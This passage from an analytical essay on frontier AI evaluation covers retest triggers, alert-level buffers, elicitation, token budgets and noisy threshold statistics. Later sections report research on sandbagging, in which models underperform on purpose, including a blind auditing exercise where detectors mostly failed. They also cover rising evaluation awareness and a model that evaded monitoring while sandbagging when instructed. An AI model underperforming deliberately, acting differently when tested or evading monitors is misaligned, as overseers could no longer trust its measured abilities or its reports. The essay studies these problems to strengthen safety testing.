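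The regular reports only partly limit this delay, because they too cover an internal model only if Anthropic uses it for fully autonomous research or has determined that it poses significantly greater risks. A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A model that Anthropic began using for fully autonomous research just after the first report's cut-off date might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months, unless the company published a separate analysis sooner.

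Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to cover safeguards as well as test results, and to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. But it was easier to tell when a test was due under version 2.2, because the deadline was six months after the last full assessment.

### Knowing that a model has improved takes a test

Both versions are partly circular, because Anthropic must examine a model to learn whether it is so much more capable than its predecessors that it requires closer examination. Without that first examination, Anthropic may never find out that an assessment was due.

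A developer can avoid this circularity by starting from an event it can recognise without measuring ability, such as a date, the end of a training run or the first day of internal use. The developer then runs a quick test and uses the result to decide whether to do a full assessment. Version 2.2 worked roughly this way, and its six-month condition also covered models whose automated scores had hardly changed. If a model had become much better at practical virology without improving at coding, a coding test would have missed the improvement, but the six-month condition would still have led to full testing eventually.

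The circularity does little harm for public models at present, because Anthropic tests each major model before release and reports the results in a system card. Internal models have no set time for testing, so the process starts only if the company itself thinks a model may be more dangerous.

Small improvements can also add up to a large one without triggering a new test. If each of six successive models is 20% better than the last on some measure, none may count as significantly more capable than its predecessor, though the sixth is about three times as good as the model before the first. Version 2.2 dealt with this by comparing each model with the last one that had been fully assessed. Version 3.4 compares it with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in a system card, so the baseline can rise with each release. This does no harm if every system card contains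 a fresh analysis, but small improvements could add up unnoticed if each card relied on the previous card's results.

### What the EU Code and the state laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to specify in advance when they will run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing it may use to answer, or what tools it has. Worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

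The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. If the developer plans such a change, it must update the report before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable public models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model and its circumstances haven't changed.

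The Code reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. This spares the developer from repeating all its work for a smaller or slightly altered version. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of the relevant abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference between the models that could raise the risk. Because the comparison relies on light benchmarks, a more dangerous model could qualify if the benchmarks were saturated or missed the ability that had improved.

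California's SB 53 ties reassessment mainly to release. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer decides which modifications are substantial and must explain in its published framework how it decides. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. It must review the framework at least once a year.

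New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. As in California, the publication duty applies to new and substantially modified models. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU Code lists giving a model more tools or more computing per answer as reasons to reassess it. The state laws leave more to the developer, who must first decide whether adding tools to an unchanged model counts as a substantial modification.

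### How ability rises without retraining

A model can become more capable in practice after a test if people give it the kinds of tools, prompts and longer reasoning that testers use for elicitation, or have many copies work together. A test result from January may therefore be outdated by June, even if nobody has trained the model further.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 show how much extra computing can raise a model's score. At its release in May 2025, the model solved 72.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. When Anthropic had it attempt each problem several times and used another model to select the best attempt, the score rose to 79.4%. This removed a quarter of the failures without changing the model that wrote the code.

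Tools made a larger difference to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It correctly answered 40% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools and about 53% with them. A developer that had tested the model only without tools would have had to revise its estimate once it gave the model access to search and code.

The gain from combining agents depends heavily on the task. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which one copy of Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of a smaller model. The system beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90% on the company's internal test, but used far more computing. With Claude Opus 4.6, a multi-agent arrangement raised the score only from 84.0% to 86.8% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A single agent already scored close to the maximum, so there was little room for improvement.

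These are a developer's own results on general tests, and they do not directly measure any increase in danger from weapons or cyberattacks. But they show that a retest trigger based only on new training will miss some gains. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic allowed for such gains by asking whether a model would stay below a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It also included some headroom in case someone modified the model, or stole and improved it, in the months after testing, but described these future effects as very difficult to estimate.

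### How far below the threshold the alert level must sit

An alert level has to leave room for the ability that models may gain before the next test. This room is the buffer. If ability doubles every d months and the tests are t months apart, then:

growth between tests = 2^(t/d)

alert level = threshold ÷ growth between tests

Time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, are a convenient example because they have grown roughly exponentially. An analysis from Fudan University cites Anthropic as saying that they double about every four months. In January 2026, METR estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

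Figures from the same analysis allow a rough check. Models could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and later ones reached about 12 hours. This 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings, which would take 30 months at one doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.6, a model at the 12-hour level, came out after only 23 months, which implies a doubling about every three months. Two models aren't enough to establish the rate, especially since estimates of long time horizons have wide margins of error, but both rates are plausible enough to plan for.

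With six months between tests, ability grows by a factor of about 2.8 if it doubles every four months and about 4.1 if it doubles every 89 days. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. The table gives the highest alert level that would still warn the developer in time.

| Time to cover | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Alert level | Growth, doubling every 89 days | Alert level |
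|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33.6 hours | 1.3 times | 31.6 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 23.8 hours | 2.0 times | 19.7 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 14.1 hours | 4.1 times | 9.7 hours |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 8.4 hours | 8.4 times | 4.7 hours |

If tests are six months apart, the alert level must be about 35% of the threshold at the slower growth rate and 24% at the faster one. With an alert level of 30 hours, a model that scored 29 hours could reach about 82 hours before the next test, even at the slower rate.

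The period an alert level must cover is usually longer than the interval between tests. If a developer tests every six months, the next round takes a month to complete, and stronger safeguards take two more months to install, the period is nine months. The last row of the table then applies, and the alert level falls to between 4.7 and 8.4 hours. If new tools could make a model's time horizon 1.5 times as long without retraining, the developer should also divide the alert level by 1.5, unless the doubling rate already includes such gains.

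A sudden jump makes the calculation unreliable, because the formula assumes steady growth and new models arrive in steps. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 14 hours, just below the six-month alert level of 14.1. At the slower rate, its successors should still be just under 40 hours at the next test. But if a new training method quadruples the time horizon in the first month, the developer has a 56-hour model and may not find out for another five months. The alert level would have to be about 3.5 hours to allow for both a fourfold jump and six months of ordinary growth, and it would then raise many false alarms.

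The growth rate can also change. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a model just under the 14.1-hour alert level could improve eightfold in six months and reach about 113 hours, nearly three times the threshold.

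Anthropic's original policy set a fixed sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, and called for a new test after every fourfold increase. On paper, the buffer covered the whole interval between tests, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. The company removed the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise number. That is a fair objection to treating six as the right number, but without any number, outsiders can't tell how much growth a developer has allowed for when it describes a model as "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

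Version 2.2 still had an alert level for automated AI research. If a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold and aim to be close to meeting its next security standard. The policy didn't specify how much time this would leave before a model reached the full threshold.

A developer can also use the last result to set the date of the next test. The time until a model's successors reach the threshold is d × log₂(threshold ÷ measured ability). With the 40-hour threshold, a developer whose best model scores 20 hours has about four months at the slower rate. If the model scores 30 hours, the developer has about 50 days at the slower rate and 37 days at the faster one. Similarly, under Version 2.2, if a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training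 to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

Testing every new model as soon as its training ends protects against jumps in capability better than an alert level does, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. But the developer may learn that a model has passed the threshold only after the model exists, and then has to hold it back while building the safeguards. An alert level is meant to give the developer time to build them in advance, so a developer needs both an alert level and a test of every new model.

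### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary measures as first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes one of them, a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training ends before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research on making the next generation more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

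Making a new model wait before it works on its successor is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own code, design and training and eventually build their successors without human involvement. A new model that started this work immediately could speed up development before anyone had studied it. The wait gives researchers some time to study it, and it begins earlier than a wait triggered by the model's release would.

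Fourteen days is about half the time that version 2.2 allowed for a full assessment. Amodei proposes that the law set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. A fixed wait can end before researchers reach a verdict, so it works best alongside a requirement to complete certain tests.

The direct effect on speed is probably small. If each generation of models took four months to develop, a 14-day wait that stopped all progress would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by about 75%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

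The rule is partly circular in the same way as the "significantly more capable" trigger. The end of training is easy to date, but someone has to decide whether the model advances the frontier. Anthropic also has to separate capability research from safety research, and the two overlap. For example, a model that finds faults in training code may make the next model both safer and more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that the company draws this line itself. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments and accepts that self-regulation is not enough.

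Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect model weights better and improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

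Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. But it accepts that there was some delay, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. The six-week delay gives Anthropic's safety teams at most that much extra safety margin. They will probably gain less, because smaller-scale internal research and development is continuing, according to Mynavi News, and better tools can still make the existing models more capable.

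## Whether a test shows all that a model can do

Even a well-timed test may not bring out everything a model can do, so a measured score is a lower bound on ability, unless the model cheated, got lucky or had seen the answers in training. Testers can't directly measure the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the measured score and the model's full ability, because they never know whether a better method of testing exists.

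Testers can narrow the gap between what a test shows and what a model can do by trying several methods and keeping the best result. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Some did better on weapons questions and others on cybersecurity, so the company counted the scores of every snapshot in its final assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports that elicitation failed on one test of the model's ability to undermine safety checks. The company got so little out of the model that it lost confidence in the result, and it had no other test ready.

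### Elicitation step by step

Testers usually deal with refusals first. On three of Anthropic's weapons-related tasks, later snapshots of Opus 4.6 scored poorly because they often refused to answer. The helpful-only version didn't refuse and scored highly. But removing refusals doesn't always reveal a dangerous ability. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of what such a campaign requires.

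Better prompts can raise a score too, but their effect is hard to predict. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Testers tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One model gained 8 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges. But some apparently irrelevant prompts also improved scores, and different models responded to different prompts, so a tester can't assume that the best prompt for one model will suit another.

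Tools can raise scores further, as they did for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. On long tasks, a model also needs a scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent and keeps track of its work. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold replaces earlier work with a summary when the text gets too long. Without something like this, a model may reach that limit long before it uses up its computing budget.

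Testers measure that budget in tokens, which include the text a model reads and the reasoning it writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. The table compares the results with what the same models achieved within a typical published budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
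|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual amount made almost no difference.

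When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers after the first, the share of tasks solved rose on all five benchmarks. The smallest gain was 6.4 percentage points, on FrontierMath, and the largest was 17.3, on Humanity's Last Exam. They counted a task as solved if any submission was right, which overstates the ability of a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it wasn't.

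A test of what a model could do for an attacker should allow as many attempts, and as much feedback, as that attacker would have. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether the attempt worked and can let the model try again, whereas someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to learn that a step failed.

The last step is to train the model further on the kind of task in the test. Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single correct demonstration, and two that weren't deliberately underperforming each gained 10 points on a benchmark. Training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, but their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves in the demonstration. Testers therefore need training examples that are different enough from the test that copying them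 doesn't help.

### How the computing budget can decide the verdict

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* plots the average number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million. The Decoder describes the curves for older models as flattening early and those for the newest as climbing steeply after 1 million tokens.

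No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, a late version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If a developer's threshold were the ability to complete this kind of attack without help, a tester would conclude that neither model had reached it after stopping at 10 million tokens, but that both had after continuing to 100 million.

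Token budgets have a similar effect on time horizons. AISI estimates that the best recent models have an 80%-success time horizon on hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. These models would cross an 8-hour threshold only with the larger budget.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first. In AISI's and METR's data, the number of tokens needed rises roughly in line with how long the task takes a person. An agent typically uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. Newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones did. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that sets its alert level from low-budget tests would therefore underestimate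 both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the resulting scores are a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

On hacking tasks, a model's success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time its token budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, this model would reach it at about 14 million tokens. A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens would measure about 17.5% and not detect that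 the model can reach the threshold.

AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, but the total cost rises because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

To find out whether a budget was large enough, testers can check whether the score was still rising when it ran out. McFadyen and colleagues use the last doubling of the budget for this:

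remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Remaining growth is the number of points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the recent trend continued. If a score rises from 48% to 50% over the last doubling of tokens, the remaining growth is 6.6 points. A curve counts as nearly flat when its remaining growth is below 1 point. On AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still above 1 point at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

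A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but the limit may come from the test. Poor handling of long texts or a cap on the number of turns can stop a model from using its tokens well. The level at which the curve flattens also matters. On The Last Ones, the curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, flattened at a low level, probably because the model couldn't do the later steps. The late version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. An earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that.

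The right budget for a test depends on whom the threshold is about. A test for a threshold about lone novices needs a budget that a lone novice could afford, while a test for one about well-funded teams needs the largest budget that might still help. As tokens get cheaper, a novice can afford more of them, so an old test result becomes less reassuring even if the model hasn't changed.

### Underperformance that comes from the model

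A model may also score below its ability because it refuses the task or makes too little effort. Recognising the test doesn't lower the score by itself, but it allows the model to underperform deliberately.

| Behaviour | Observation that points to it | What can mislead a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines in writing, and a helpful-only version scores higher | Training may remove open refusals and leave hidden underperformance |
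| Lack of effort | Scores fall on long or tedious tasks, including harmless ones | Dangerous tasks are often long and tedious too |
| Evaluation awareness | The model mentions being tested, or its internal activity indicates it | A model may recognise a test and still do its best |
| Sandbagging | Scores are low only where a high score would have consequences, and recover after training on a correct example | Honest models also improve with training |

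Anthropic found a mild case of low effort while reviewing the training of Opus 4.6, which sometimes avoided tasks that required a lot of counting by hand. A tester who suspects low effort can give a model a harmless task of the same length and tedium. If the model does just as badly on that task, it probably isn't hiding a dangerous ability.

Sandbagging is harder to establish because a tester has to show that the model has the ability, didn't use it, and held back deliberately. Further training can help show the first two. The third requires evidence about why the model did badly, such as its written reasoning or a score that drops only when the model has reason to think it is being tested.

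### A blind exercise in detecting sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues tested whether skilled people could identify sandbagging models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on some tests and could restore their full performance at will, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

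The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each honest model, and the only model it judged fit for release was sandbagging. One of the honest models was a copy of a small model that the team was using as a trusted reference. The copy had been padded to look larger, so the team expected it to do better and was 95% confident that it was sandbagging.

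Probes were more useful. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, here one associated with deception. The probes clearly flagged the sandbagging model that the team missed, but they also responded to some of the odd habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

For the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration sharply raised the scores of the sandbagging model the team had missed, and its estimate that the model was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one honest model. But its estimate for the other sandbagging model fell from 93% to 49%, because it ran out of time to train that model on hacking challenges, the only task on which the model underperformed. The final result was two out of five. Later analysis found that training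 on hacking challenges would have raised that model's score by about 35 points, probably enough to expose it.

The team had done better in a 40-hour trial with simpler models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other, and did not wrongly flag any of the three honest ones. The honest models in that trial had no distracting habits, and the sandbagging ones made more obvious mistakes.

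Across the whole analysis, training on a demonstration from the right task always restored the hidden ability. It also improved some models that had no hidden ability, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This may not matter much for a threshold decision, because a developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score without knowing why the first was low. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, at least for now, developers train models on examples of the test task before measuring them. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them train the model.

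It is unclear how well this would work on a model that sandbagged without being deliberately trained to. The red team had trained its models to underperform, and that kind of underperformance may be easier to undo. Both sandbagging models in the main exercise came from the same original model, and only one blue team took part. The tests also had clear right answers, but for an open-ended task at the limit of human expertise, the developer may have no correct demonstration to train on.

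### Evaluation awareness

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The rise suggests that a model can become much more likely to recognise tests as its training continues, but it doesn't show that the model scored lower as a result.

Anthropic studied whether Opus 4.6 behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Its researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and prompts that described an ordinary conversation. They then suppressed the difference and ran several tests again. The model was less likely to mention that it was being tested, and it became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Its scores on two sets of questions about practical biology didn't change significantly.

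If the model had been answering biology questions badly because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should have raised its scores. The scores did not change, which is some evidence against sandbagging, but the suppression was incomplete. In a different test, the researchers used another AI system to interpret the model's internal activity. That system still found signs of test awareness fairly often in runs where the model hardly ever mentioned being tested, so written comments can badly understate how often a model recognises a test. The biology questions were also separate from the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic used for its thresholds.

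### Anthropic's transcript check for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic checked the threshold tests for sandbagging by sampling 1,000 transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final model and a helpful-only version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered doing any of these. A researcher reviewed the grader's findings wherever it flagged possible sandbagging or gave a score of at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

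If a grader finds no sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, assuming the grader would recognise every case. If it caught only half of them, the limit would be about 0.6%. If a model sandbagged without writing anything suspicious, the grader might catch almost no cases, and the sample would reveal very little.

Anthropic also checked for scores that fell during training, which could happen if a model learned to underperform partway through. Scores on eight of about 200 tasks clearly dropped between an earlier snapshot and a later one. The company attributed three of the drops to refusals, two to tests that were nearly saturated and easy to cheat on, and one to a quirk in how the model handled short contexts. It didn't fully understand the other two, both on tasks related to weapons, but a brief investigation suggested they were harmless variation.

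Falling scores are weak evidence of sandbagging, since newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks in AISI's analysis, depending on the set of tests. Looking for falling scores could also miss sandbagging, because a model that underperformed from the first snapshot would show no drop, and one that improved while holding back could still show a rising score.

Anthropic accepts that subtle sandbagging could easily escape these checks if the model never put it into words. It is reassured because it believes a current model is unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing its intention. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that nobody should count on this continuing, and suspects it would stop being true just when sandbagging became most dangerous. The objection is strong, because a model that plans well enough to sandbag for strategic reasons may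 also plan well enough to avoid revealing it. The best answer is to use methods that don't depend on what the model writes, such as training it on correct examples.

### Later system cards

According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model mentions being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Results from Petri, an automated tool for auditing models' behaviour, suggest the opposite, but Anthropic appears confident that those results are wrong. When two measures disagree about which model is more aware of being tested, neither is a firm basis for correcting a test score.

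In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests of the model's conduct can establish. Sify reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed in some tests without being caught. Astra was following instructions, so these results don't show that it would underperform deliberately without being told to. But they weaken the case for relying on a model to reveal its intentions.

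According to a blog post from MindStudio, a software vendor, the card says evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was covertly sandbagging. This makes little difference to OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, because sandbagging can only make a model look less capable than it is. It matters much more when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is still below a threshold.

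## Reading a crossing from noisy scores

A model that finishes a task in six of ten attempts today may finish it in four of ten tomorrow, even if nobody has changed the model or the test. However well testers draw out a model's ability, they see only a sample of what it does, and they have to decide from that sample whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### Which hypothesis has to be disproved

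An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that one hypothesis is true. The tester rejects that hypothesis only if results at least as extreme as the actual ones would be improbable if it were true, which by convention means a probability below 5%. With little data, the tester usually doesn't reject the starting hypothesis, whichever one it was.

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at finishing the attack in half of all attempts and gives each model ten runs. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would finish nine or more times about 1% of the time, and eight or more times about 5.5% of the time. A developer that assumes the model is below the threshold therefore needs at least nine successes to change its mind. By the same reasoning, a developer that assumes the model is above the threshold needs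 at least nine failures. Any result from two to eight successes would leave both developers' assumptions unchanged.

The late version of Claude Mythos Preview finished six times, and an earlier version finished three times. A developer that demands proof of danger would place both versions below this threshold, while one that demands proof of safety would place both above it. More runs would narrow the range of results on which the two developers disagree. With 100 runs, they would disagree only about results from 42 to 58 successes.

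In assessing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic started by assuming the model was over the capability threshold for known weapons and below it for novel ones. A precautionary designation means that a model is treated as over the threshold unless evidence shows that it is safe.

The wording of the threshold can also change how much evidence is needed to show that a model is above or below it. If the threshold is being able to finish the attack at all, a single genuine success proves that the model has crossed it, but no number of failures can completely rule out a crossing.

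### What a series of failures can rule out

If a model's true success rate is p, the probability that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at the usual standard:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. If it fails all of a hundred attempts, the bound is about 3%. To rule out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level, a tester needs 299 straight failures. For large numbers of attempts, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

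Ten failures in a row can make a model look less capable than it is. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, yet an attacker who could run it 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker limited to one or two attempts would probably fail. The number of failures a tester needs to see before concluding that a model is below the threshold therefore depends on which attacker the threshold describes.

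These limits also hold only for the prompts, tools and token budget that the testers used.

### Three successes against six

It is also unclear whether the later version of Mythos Preview was better at the attack than the earlier one. Three successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, and six in ten give about 26% to 88%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of cases.) The intervals overlap over most of their length.

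Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Given nine successes in the twenty runs, it calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally able models. That probability is about 0.37, so the runs alone do not show a difference.

They don't show that the versions are equally capable either. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Counting only finished attacks also discards information, because a run that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 2. The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, and AISI's curves for that measure give some reason to think the later version was stronger.

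### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The 5% convention takes no account of what each error would cost. Let p now stand for the probability that the model is over the line, c_f for the cost of a false alarm and c_m for the cost of a miss. Treating the model as over the line has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_f, because the safeguards are wasted only if the model is really below. Treating it as below has an expected cost of p × c_m. Treating it as over the line is the cheaper choice when

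p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%. It should wait until the probability exceeds 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Unlike the result of a significance test, this probability also depends on what the developer believed before testing. Suppose models over the line succeed on some task 30% of the time and models below it 5%, and the developer initially gives a 20% chance that its model is over the line. Ten runs would change that estimate as follows.

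| Successes in 10 runs | Probability that the model is over the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 86% |

If missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act after a single success, although the model is probably still below the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait for three successes. The decision also depends on the developer's initial estimate. A developer that was 60% sure of a crossing before testing would still put the probability at 6.6% after ten failures, which is enough to act on under the 19-to-1 weighting.

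Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened, so the numbers in such a calculation are partly guesses. Letting a developer choose them also creates a conflict of interest, since the developer bears most of the burden of a false alarm and other people would bear most of the harm from a miss. But a developer that refuses to assign numbers still makes the trade-off whenever it decides how much evidence to require, and the formula at least makes that choice visible. The formula also supports a graded response. If another round of testing counts as a loss of only 0.1 on the same scale, a 0.5% chance of a crossing is enough to justify it, which is why an alert level can be set much lower than the threshold itself.

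### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizons show how these problems arise in a widely used indicator. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six runs at each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task. In a simple form, with t for the human working time:

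probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
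|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Opus 4.6 appears to be twice as capable as GPT-5.2 at 50% reliability, but the two are almost level at 80%. A developer with an 8-hour threshold at 50% reliability would conclude that Opus 4.6 had crossed it, while one with a 90-minute threshold at 80% reliability would see hardly any change between the models.

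The curve for Opus 4.6 is also quite flat, with b at about 0.6. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, its horizon would be nearly 17 hours. An error of five percentage points is small for this kind of test, but here it changes the estimated horizon by about 40%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

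### Mythos Preview at the ceiling

To put an upper bound on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and Mythos Preview went further. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which were that long.

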